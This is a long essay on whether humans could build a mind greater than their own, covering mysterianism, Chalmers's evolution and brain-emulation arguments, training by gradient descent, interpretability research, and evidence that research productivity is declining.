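McGinn thinks consciousness is "not that hard to construct" from an engineer's point of view, according to Kuhn's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026. Simple forms of consciousness, such as pain, appeared early in evolution and did not need a very complex brain. Language came much later and needed a more complex one, yet people understand its basic principle of combining words fairly well. McGinn concludes that a simpler thing can be harder for humans to understand than a more complex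 one. His argument from evolution has the same weakness as Good's comparison of lizards and babies. Still, the leading defender of cognitive closure doesn't regard it as a barrier to building minds.

McGinn's list of mysteries also includes meaning and knowledge, which seem closer to intelligence than pain does. Engineers probably don't need a theory of these either. They built calculators without settling what numbers are, which philosophers still debate.

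Chomsky's mystery is more of a threat, since any intelligent system needs some way of choosing what to do. If humans can never find out how people choose, they can never design a machine to copy the human method, but they could still give a machine a different one. AlphaGo Zero's designers, for example, didn't need to know how a human master picks her moves.

In a reply to a comment on his post *Mysterian News* (2026), McGinn went further and said he would not rule out AI solving the mind-body problem. He thought an AI would lack the biases that come with human senses, but that people might not understand its solution. If an AI did solve the problem, humans would have built a machine that could answer a question they could not answer themselves.

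### Understanding without picturing

McGinn's critics also doubt that feeling baffled is good evidence about what humans can find out. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that "understanding" can mean either having an accurate theory of something in the world or feeling that one has grasped a theory, which is possible even when the theory is false. Someone can fully grasp Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, in which the sun goes around the Earth.

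Conversely, people might have a true theory and never get an intuitive feel for it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn overlooks this possibility. McGinn describes how people's heads spin when they think about consciousness and the brain, then concludes that the correct theory is out of reach.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, illustrate the difference with the tesseract, a cube in four dimensions. Hardly anyone can picture one, but its properties are easy to calculate. Each corner of a square has two coordinates that can be 0 or 1, which makes $2^2 = 4$ corners. A cube has $2^3 = 8$, so a tesseract has $2^4 = 16$. Four edges meet at each corner of the tesseract, and every edge joins two corners:

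$$\frac{16 \times 4}{2} = 32 \text{ edges}$$

The calculation is reliable even for someone who has no idea what the shape would look like.

Quantum mechanics is a more important case. The physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it, yet its predictions are extremely accurate. Boudry and colleagues also note that experts slowly develop a feel for it. A beginner has to trust the mathematics, but an experienced physicist can often estimate the answer before calculating it, or sense when an answer is wrong. Engineers use quantum mechanics to design the transistors in every computer. If people found an equally strange theory of intelligence, they could use it in the same way.

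This reply doesn't show that people will find such a theory. McGinn could be right that humans lack the concepts they need, even if he is wrong to infer this from their bafflement. But he would need other evidence, and he admits that the long history of failure he mentions is "scarcely conclusive".

### How far tools can reach

The comparison with dogs also overlooks the supports humans have for thinking, such as libraries. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) divides these supports into three kinds. Other people share the work and pass on what earlier generations learned, logic and mathematics let people reason reliably about things they can't picture, and devices such as telescopes and computers detect and process what an unaided brain could not. Boudry and colleagues complain that writers like McGinn keep describing the limits of a mind without such supports. Climate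 scientists, for example, can use computers to model a future climate that no human brain could work out unaided.

In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They see that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized, slow-moving objects, and report that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then. The story is a good warning against inferring a species' limits from its brain. It is weaker evidence that humans will overcome the barriers that remain, since people can only list the ones they have already crossed.

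The British physicist David Deutsch is much more confident. When the science writer John Horgan asked him about consciousness for Scientific American, Deutsch answered that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he based his optimism partly on the universality of computers, the property that Turing had cited in his answer to Lovelace. Deutsch argued that people are universal in a similar sense, so a cleverer being could outdo them only in speed or memory, and people can add both with machines.

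Being able to understand any explanation doesn't mean being able to find it. A general-purpose computer can run the best possible chess program, but that doesn't help anyone write it. Even if Deutsch is right that people can in principle understand any explanation, they might search for one for a million years without finding it. His phrase "worth understanding" also makes the claim hard to test, because a defender could always say that whatever people failed to understand wasn't worth understanding.

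The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees with Deutsch and expects science to "hit the buffers at some point". He says humans may be as unaware of some ideas as a monkey is of Darwinism, and that attempts to understand very complex systems such as the brain may be the first to fail. He also suggests that neither brains nor machines can ever know everything about themselves. This is probably true, but it has little to do with whether people can build a better mind, just as people can boil a glass of water without knowing the position of each molecule.

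Wolpert (2022) argues in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* that the human mind is probably very limited. Brains use a lot of energy for their weight, so natural selection should have given humans only as much brainpower as they needed to survive on the African savannah. As evidence, he notes that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. But this argument doesn't easily explain how humans went on to discover quantum physics, which was no use on the savannah. Wolpert partly recognises this problem and asks why humans have abilities so far beyond what they needed.

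His second argument is statistical. Every other species that has ever lived has lacked the ability to understand physical reality fully, so humans probably lack it too. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that if something has happened in all $n$ cases so far, the chance of an exception next time is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

If none of a billion other species can fully understand physical reality, the chance that humans can would be about one in a billion. This argument is crude, as Wolpert says. By the same reasoning, humans had almost no chance of reaching the Moon, because no other species had done it. The argument treats humans as a random pick from all species, but they already differ from the rest in having science. Building a greater intelligence would also require much less than fully understanding physical reality.

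Wolpert accepts that language, mathematics and technology have greatly extended human thought. But he suspects that human mathematics is limited because people ultimately express it in human language, which he thinks is very limited. If so, more mathematics might not take people past the limits of the minds that invented it. He could be right, and people with such limits would find them very hard to detect. This is less worrying for tools that people can check against the world. An X-ray detector responds to things no human eye can see, whether or not its inventor could imagine them.

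### Who has to prove what?

Tools cannot remove every limit. No instrument will show what lies beyond the visible universe, and no computer can get around Gödel's theorems. A weaker form of Hayek's point also still holds. People with computers may be able to store a full description of one brain, but they could not store a complete, up-to-date description of themselves and all their computers.

Other limits may come from the tools and from the number of people needed to use them. The blog post *Peak Intelligence* (2019) asks whether people might reach a limit on managing complexity before they reach one on comprehending the world. On a very large project, a thousand specialists may each understand their own part while nobody notices that two of the parts don't fit together. Boudry and colleagues expect that if progress ends, it will do so gradually, with each step taking more effort than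 the last but no point at which the next becomes impossible. That would be a practical limit, but it could stop a species as effectively as an absolute one if the effort required rose quickly enough.

Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a mystery is permanent. That person has to show that no combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented yet, would bring people any closer to a solution. This is nearly impossible to show, but "never" is a very strong claim. It would be unfair to demand the same proof from Rees, who says only that humans may hit a limit. Deutsch does need a proof, because "nothing" is as strong a word as "never". Boudry and colleagues avoid this problem by conceding that they can't rule out an abrupt end to human inquiry.

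The argument that humans will never build a greater mind because they cannot understand their own depends on two claims. The first is that some feature of the mind will always baffle people, and the second is that people cannot build a greater mind without understanding that feature. For decades McGinn has argued that the first claim is true of consciousness, but his remarks about engineering count against the second.

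## Can a mind be copied, evolved or trained instead of designed?

Parents make minds without understanding them, so engineers might do the same. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected to Chalmers that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people might instead copy a brain in physical detail, run an artificial version of evolution or train a machine, and that none of these requires it.

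Evolution still needs a test of success and an enormous number of trials, copying needs detailed measurements of a brain, and training needs examples or some way to score answers. A method could also work but get no further than human-level intelligence, so Chalmers asks whether each method is extendible, meaning easy to improve. He added in reply to McDermott that the improvements don't have to go on forever, because a small amount is enough to get from a human-level system to a greater one.

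### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers argues from evolution as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI, probably within centuries.
3. So there will be human-level AI, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

Evolution produced human intelligence without having any intelligence or foresight. People have both, so Chalmers thinks they should be able to produce such intelligence much faster. To show what a critic would have to deny, he specifies that evolution did this mechanically and without miracles. A critic might argue, for example, that evolution needed an extraordinary amount of luck.

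Luck in the evolution of human intelligence is hard to rule out, because people would be here to ask the question however unlikely their evolution was. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with something like people. In the other, only one in $10^{1000}$ of those planets does. If intelligence is that rare, engineers who repeated the whole of evolution on a computer would almost certainly get nothing intelligent.

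Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. One person, who knows the set-up, finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms.

The self-sampling assumption tells her to reason as if she were a random pick from everyone who exists. After heads she was certain to be in one of those rooms, and after tails she had only a 1% chance, so heads is much more likely:

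$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{10}{1000}} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that many people exist, so before she looks at her room number, she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Seeing the number then cancels this out, leaving her at even odds.

If people reason by self-sampling alone, their existence is no evidence about whether evolution was easy or hard, because every observer evolved in either case. Self-indication favors easy evolution by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, because easy evolution would produce that many times as many observers. Shulman and Bostrom work out that someone who accepted this should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on easy evolution, even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable. That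 person would also have to be certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if there was any chance of it to begin with. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but it settles a biological question without any biological evidence, so it is a weak basis for optimism about AI.

Animals outside the human line provide better evidence, because humans would be here to ask the question whether or not those animals had become clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory and tool use. The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Learning and tool use were therefore probably not the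 lucky step.

Evolution could still have been lucky in producing something that all these animals inherited. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, and the animals' wormlike ancestor already had one. Luck could also have been needed to get from crow-level to human-level intelligence, which only one surviving species has reached. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following, as humans may have done by driving their closest relatives to extinction. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways intelligence could be hard to evolve, but is still consistent with it being exceedingly hard. Chalmers accepted that these doubts were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

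### Repeating evolution on a computer

In artificial evolution, a programmer creates a population of candidates, tests each one, copies the best with random changes and repeats the process. The programmer has to know how to represent a candidate and how to score it, but not what a good one looks like. Engineers have used the method for small problems with clear scores. In 2006, NASA launched spacecraft with an antenna whose oddly bent shape came from an evolutionary program. Nobody has produced anything like a general intelligence this way.

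The obvious difficulty is the amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much it would take to simulate every nervous system that evolution had to work with:

- About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them as many neurons as a fruit fly, about $10^5$, makes $10^{24}$ neurons, and they multiplied by ten to cover all other animals.
- Nervous systems have existed for somewhat less than a billion years. To get through a billion years in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life.
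- Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from about one arithmetic operation a second, in the crudest models, to about ten billion in the most detailed.

They concluded that the computer would need to perform between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations a second for a year. Multiplying their own figures gives a low end nearer $10^{34}$, or about $3\times10^{41}$ operations over the year. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached a similar total of about $10^{41}$ operations in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Repeating evolution would therefore take about a million billion times as much computing as training one of those models.

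These figures describe what evolution used, and engineers could probably manage with much less computation. Much of natural selection went into traits like resistance to parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that are always fatal. Dangerous surroundings also make intelligence less useful, since an animal that dies young has little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding these inefficiencies would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. But their estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, and if human evolution was a rare accident, engineers might have to simulate a great many planets.

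If artificial evolution ever reached the human level, it could probably go further. Chalmers expects people would soon be able to improve the algorithm or keep it running. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he called simulated evolution the most plausible route to an intelligence explosion. So far that guess looks wrong, because training has got much further than simulated evolution with far less computing.

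### Copying a brain

In his main argument, Chalmers instead claims that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a good enough emulation would be a human-level AI. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. This argument doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was, because working brains already exist and people can examine them.

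Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the field into recording the activity of brains, mapping their wiring and simulating them. In practice a team would have to do roughly the following:

1. Preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. Use software to follow every nerve cell from slice to slice and find the synapses, the points where one cell passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
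3. Record activity in living brains of the same kind, to find out how the cells respond to signals and how their connections change with experience.
4. Build a simulation in which model cells with these properties follow the wiring map.
5. Connect the simulation to a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

The team has to know how cells work and which physical details matter. It could leave out something that turns out to be essential, such as a chemical that changes how whole regions respond. But nobody on the team needs to know what any particular group of cells is for.

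| Animal | Neurons | State of the work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | wiring mapped in the 1980s, activity data still incomplete |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in a female brain, about 166,700 in a male brain and nerve cord | wiring mapped, simple simulations running |
| Mouse | about 70 million | parts of the brain mapped |
| Human | about 86 billion | tiny samples mapped |

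In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly that walked and groomed itself under the control of 139,255 model neurons, wired according to a real fly's brain. In this kind of model, a cell's voltage builds up as signals arrive and slowly leaks away, and the cell fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the strengths of the connections never change, so the simulated fly cannot form a memory. A copy of a human brain with the same defect could not learn the name of someone it had just met, let alone do research.

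Six months later scientists published a map of every connection in the brain and nerve cord of an adult male fly, which UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes as the first for any male animal. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026) that the work took ten years and 44 person-years of manual correction. Two days after publication, a graduate student named Evan Smith had a simulation based on the map flying in the video game Minecraft, with the language model GPT-6 Astra as his only help. Once a map exists, a rough simulation is quick to make, but it is much harder to establish whether the simulated fly does what a real fly would do in the same situation.

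Correcting a map by hand takes about half an hour per neuron, so a map of a human brain would take about 23 million person-years to correct. Even for a mouse brain, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for corrections alone, compared with $200 million to $300 million for the images. Better software could greatly reduce this work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost of mapping falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a human brain map would cost about $86 billion.

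The same summary names data as the main obstacle, ahead of computers and algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded a whole brain's activity at the level of single cells, even in the worm. The summary forecasts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. For humans, the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests a few decades, while Chalmers argued only for a timescale of a few centuries. Everyone who works specifically on emulation could fit into one workshop room, so slow progress so far is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

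Even a perfect emulation wouldn't exceed the human level by itself. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not produce more intelligent systems, since an exact copy of a physicist is only as good at physics as the original. People would have to do something else with the copy, such as run it faster. An emulated mathematician running at a thousand times normal speed would do a century of work in about five weeks. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, but a large team of such copies would beat any living mathematician to almost any result.

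People could also try thousands of modifications to the copies, keep those that improved performance and undo the rest, which nobody could do to a living person. This might fail if the human brain is what Chalmers calls a local maximum, with no easy path from it to something more intelligent. He doesn't find that very plausible, and there is no particular reason to think evolution tried every small change, especially those that would have made a head too large for birth or used too much energy.

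### Adjusting a network by its errors

Training works by measuring a network's error and changing its weights to reduce it, but the algorithm has to find out which way to change them. Suppose a tiny network has one weight, $w$, and multiplies whatever number it receives by $w$. It should turn 2 into 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is $(2-6)^2 = 16$. Calculus gives the slope, which is how quickly the error $E$ changes as $w$ changes:

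$$\frac{dE}{dw} = 2\,(2w-6)\times 2 = -16$$

The slope is negative, so increasing $w$ will reduce the error. The algorithm moves $w$ against the slope by a small fraction of its size, here 0.05:

$$w_{\text{new}} = 1 - 0.05 \times (-16) = 1.8$$

The output is now 3.6 and the squared error has fallen to 5.76. Another step takes $w$ to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

Anyone could solve this example by division, but a large language model has billions of weights or more, and nobody could work out directly what they should be. During the first stage of training, the model processes a text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The lower the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, the larger its error. A method called backpropagation works backwards from this error through the layers and finds the slope for every weight in a single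 pass. The pass takes about twice as much computing as producing the output. Testing the weights one at a time would take about a billion runs to get the same information for a network with a billion weights.

Training takes far less computing than evolution for two reasons. First, natural selection gets little more from an animal's life than a count of its surviving offspring, whereas a training algorithm can use a single sentence to calculate which way to adjust every weight in the network. Second, a network that learns from human writing starts with the products of evolution and thousands of years of culture, so it doesn't have to rediscover them.

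Builders need to know which kinds of network train well, where to find data and what to measure, but not how to do the task themselves. An engineer who speaks no Finnish can train a network to translate it if there are enough translated texts to learn from. Training has produced all of the leading AI systems of 2026.

### What builders have learned afterwards

Until recently, researchers could explain very little of what happens inside these networks. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reviews the earlier findings in an October 2026 essay. In 2023, a team at Anthropic scored how well people could explain individual neurons in a small language model, and the median score was 0 out of 14. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Researchers usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network without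 enough neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. The most famous example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata now thinks the field misread this evidence, as he explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he looked at each of these two poles separately. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common history. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

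Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They describe a neuron that becomes active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the answer "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that the models usually spread a fact over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to it.

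A good explanation should also allow predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another open model. Using only a description, a second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that someone who wants to explain a particular output can ignore most of the network.

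Larger models may be less convenient to study. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, in which bigger models needed more neurons at each step, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these methods work on those companies' private models, though some of the methods probably would.

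Knowing what the neurons do is also not enough to know how a network solves a hard problem, just as an engineer could understand every gate in a processor without knowing what program it was running. Builders can't simply ask the model, either. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that language models, much like people, can report on only a small part of their internal processing. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years aiming to understand networks completely, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved towards work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as finding out why a model had misbehaved.

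Builders understand trained networks much better than they did in 2023, but they had working networks long before that. Chalmers expected something similar of brain emulation, where people could make a working copy first and develop the theory later by experimenting on it. Good believed that building an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of thought, but it now looks doubtful that the understanding has to come first.

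### Does human data set a ceiling?

Chalmers thought a system made by training would probably be extendible, because people could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. But if the system learns from human examples, better training might only make it imitate people more accurately. A network that predicts human writing gets its lowest error by reproducing what people write, including their mistakes.

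This argument is weaker than it looks, even for a system that learns only from human data. No one has read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written, so a system that only matched the specialists in each field would know far more than any of them. Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. A chemist can read a new compound's melting point off an instrument, but a network that predicts the number has to work it out from what it knows about chemistry. To predict such sentences more accurately, the network has to learn more about compounds, and nothing in the training limits it to what chemists already know.

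Imitators can also remove some of the errors they copy. Suppose three players each find the right move 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If they vote, the majority is right more often than any of them:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

A network that has learned how often people choose each move can imitate a vote among them by always playing the most popular one. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained networks on chess games by fairly weak players, and some of the networks played better than anyone whose games they had learned from. But voting can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes. If none of the players would consider giving up a queen, the majority won't choose to either. Ashby had the same worry about the mediocre designer.

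To get past shared mistakes, a system needs a source of correction other than human examples. AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go. For problems in mathematics or programming, developers can use an automatic check:

1. The system makes many attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by running the code or verifying every step of a proof.
3. Training makes the choices that led to successful attempts more likely.
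4. The system moves on to harder problems as it improves.

The checker works even if no one knows a solution in advance. If the system finds a proof that no mathematician would have tried, the checker accepts it like any other, and training makes the system more likely to use similar reasoning again.

The method works only if some attempts succeed. A system that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand tries, which would give it a success to learn from. If its success rate is one in a trillion, it will almost certainly fail every time and learn nothing. Human data can bring a system to the point where it sometimes solves hard problems, and practice on gradually harder problems can then take it further. Human examples are then a starting point, and how far the system can improve depends on the supply of problems and the reliability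 of the checks.

For many tasks no program can check the answers, so developers pay people to compare them. Training is then limited by how well people can judge answers. This limit is looser than a limit on what people can design, since they can often recognise better work than they could produce. Many diners can tell a great meal from a good one, though they could cook neither. But people can also prefer a well-written wrong answer, and training on their preferences will then produce more answers like it.

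Experiments can sometimes replace human judgement. For example, a trial can show whether a drug helps patients, whatever the experts expected. But a drug trial can take years to produce one result, while a proof checker can produce thousands in an afternoon. Machines that learn from checked results will therefore probably surpass humans much sooner in mathematics than in medicine.

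## Are humans inventive enough, and could research stall first?

Training lets people build systems they don't fully understand, but somebody still had to invent neural networks, backpropagation and the chips that run them. Building a greater intelligence may take more inventions like these. Humans might not be inventive enough to make them, or research might become so slow and expensive that people give up.

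### Just clever enough for civilisation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He argued that human ancestors became more intelligent over millions of years and started a civilisation once some of them were clever enough. People then went from the first farms to computers in about 12,000 years, which gave their brains little time to change. People today should therefore be only slightly above the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation.

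A model with two thresholds makes it easier to see what follows from this. Let $C$ be the inventive ability that a species needs to start a civilisation, $G$ the ability it needs to build a greater intelligence, and $H$ the human level. Suppose that human ability was rising by 1% every 12,000 years, and that civilisation began as soon as it reached $C$. Then

$$C \le H \le 1.01\,C$$

$G$ does not appear in this. If $C$ is 100, humans are at 100 or 101, but $G$ could be 80, 101 or 500. Von Neumann's complexity threshold doesn't help locate $G$ either, because it concerns reproduction, not invention.

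Bostrom's argument is a good reason to think that greater minds are possible, because it would be a strange coincidence if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that anything could have. But it is no reason to think that humans can build such a mind, and it may even be slightly discouraging. If building one is harder than starting a civilisation, a species that was barely intelligent enough to start a civilisation may not be intelligent enough to build a greater mind.

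Humans may be somewhat further above $C$ than Bostrom supposed. People in the Middle East, New Guinea and the Americas invented farming independently within the last 12,000 years, although their ancestors had lived apart for much longer. Their common ancestors, who lived roughly 50,000 years ago, probably already had the ability but were held back by something else, perhaps the ice-age climate. At the rate assumed in the model, though, 50,000 years would add only about 4%.

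Tools make a much bigger difference. The builder is a scaffolded mind, so if tools multiply human ability by $T$, humans can build a greater intelligence once

$$H \times T \ge G$$

Human brains do not have to change for this to happen. Writing, mathematics and computers have already increased $T$ enormously, and every useful invention increases it further. The model can't show whether $T$ will get high enough, which depends on how long people can keep inventing.

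People could also try to raise $H$, for example by breeding geniuses, as Good suggested. Suppose genetic engineers made the average person 10% cleverer than Einstein, and that human brains could go no further without serious problems. Even those people might fall short of $G$. But natural selection favoured brains that helped people survive as hunter-gatherers, so even if brains are close to the best possible for that, they may still have plenty of room to improve at designing algorithms.

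### Geniuses and rocket cars

Human brains are all very similar, yet only a few people make great discoveries. This seems to suggest that small changes to a mind make a large difference, so engineers who reach the human level will easily get past it. I. J. Good assumed something like this when he guessed that a machine with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than one with the potential of an ordinary baby.

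Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains the mistake by imagining a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. The owner is also building a car of her own, which can't yet match the slowest of them. The slow rocket cars are slow because something in them is broken, so she would be wrong to expect her own car to be rocketing along soon after it reaches two miles an hour. A mechanic could fix a broken fuel tank in an afternoon because the broken car already contains nearly all of the design work, but turning the first car that could go faster than two miles an hour into a rocket car might take two centuries.

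Differences between people may be like differences between those cars. Harmful mutations keep appearing and natural selection removes them slowly, so people would vary in intelligence however hard it was to improve on the basic human design. Newton may have had a better copy of that design, rather than a better design. Engineers can't count on improving AI so easily by repairing flaws like these. Grace told a commenter that the best AI is by definition the best that people have designed, so it would be odd if it were a broken copy of something better.

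Her argument removes one reason for optimism but doesn't show that the task is hard. She agreed with another commenter that AI far beyond human abilities was likely.

### Babbage's engines

Babbage is a useful test case because he imagined a machine, worked out much of its design and failed to build it. His first large project, Difference Engine No. 1, was designed to calculate mathematical tables using only addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences always grow by 2. To find the next square, the machine would add 2 to 7 and then add that 9 to 16, which gives 25.

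The British government began funding Babbage's Difference Engine in 1823. The toolmaker Joseph Clement made about 12,000 of its roughly 25,000 parts, and by 1832 he had assembled a small working section. He stopped work a year later after falling out with Babbage over money. In 1834 Babbage had the idea for the Analytical Engine, which would have been a general-purpose computer, and officials began to wonder whether the older machine was still worth finishing. The government abandoned it in 1842 after spending £17,470, enough to buy about 22 steam locomotives.

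Babbage kept changing the design of the Analytical Engine until he died in 1871, and he never had the money to build it. In the late 1840s he designed a simpler calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, which needed only about 8,000 parts, but the government turned that down too.

The Science Museum in London tested the long-popular explanation that Victorian workshops could not make parts precisely enough. It built Difference Engine No. 2 from Babbage's drawings, using modern machine tools but making the parts no more precise than Clement's surviving ones. The builders had to correct a few small mistakes in the drawings. They finished the calculating section in 1991 at a cost of nearly £300,000, and it worked correctly with 31-digit numbers.

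Lack of precision therefore didn't stop Babbage, but cost may have. Modern tools can make thousands of nearly identical parts, while Clement's men had to do much of the work by hand. Even so, a Swedish printer, Georg Scheutz, and his son Edvard read about Babbage's difference engine and finished a smaller one in 1853, with less money and less exact parts.

Nobody has built the Analytical Engine, so the museum's success doesn't show that Babbage could have built a general-purpose computer. But his failure was weak evidence about what humans could build, because engineers first made working general-purpose computers in the 1940s, more than a century after he thought of the idea, using electrical parts he didn't have.

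Babbage's case is encouraging, but his problem was easier than building a greater intelligence. He had detailed drawings, and nobody has ever had drawings for a greater intelligence. People also remember him partly because others later succeeded. They are less likely to remember inventors who spent their lives on machines that could never work.

### Do good ideas run out?

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues studied how much research it takes to keep progress going. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they treated the speed of progress as the product of two quantities:

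$$\text{rate of progress} = \text{research effort} \times \text{research productivity}$$

Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. If productivity halves, a field needs twice as many researchers to advance at the same speed.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern called Moore's law. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites their finding that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. To keep up the same pace, companies needed eighteen times as much research effort after 43 years. As a yearly growth factor, that is

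$$18^{1/43} \approx 1.07$$

The number of researchers therefore had to grow by about 7% a year, doubling roughly every ten years. A field with 1,000 researchers in 1971 would have needed 18,000 in 2014. If the trend continued for another century, it would need about 15 million. Countries can move more people into research for a while, but they can't keep up that rate forever.

Thorstad, a philosopher, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier. His example is new medicines. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

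New fields can create more room for improvement, as transistors did when the valves in early computers could not get much better. But figures for the whole economy suggest that new fields have not made up for the decline in old ones.

Ideas can get harder to find without running out, though. Chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years, and each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the number of researchers had then stayed fixed, the next ten doublings would have taken about 39 years instead of 20. Progress would have kept slowing without ever stopping. Whether such a slowdown would prevent people from building a greater intelligence depends on how much more progress that requires. The slowdown would hardly matter over two more doublings, but a hundred would take millions of years.

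### The proportionality thesis

Research on intelligence might not follow this pattern, because the systems it produces can do research themselves. Chalmers relied on this possibility in his proportionality thesis, which assumes that design ability grows at least in proportion to intelligence.

Small departures from this assumption make a large difference. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, it builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. If intelligence can be measured this way, the 73rd machine will be about a thousand times as intelligent as the people who started the process. But if each gain is a tenth smaller than the last (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), no machine will ever be more than about 2.7 times as intelligent as those people.

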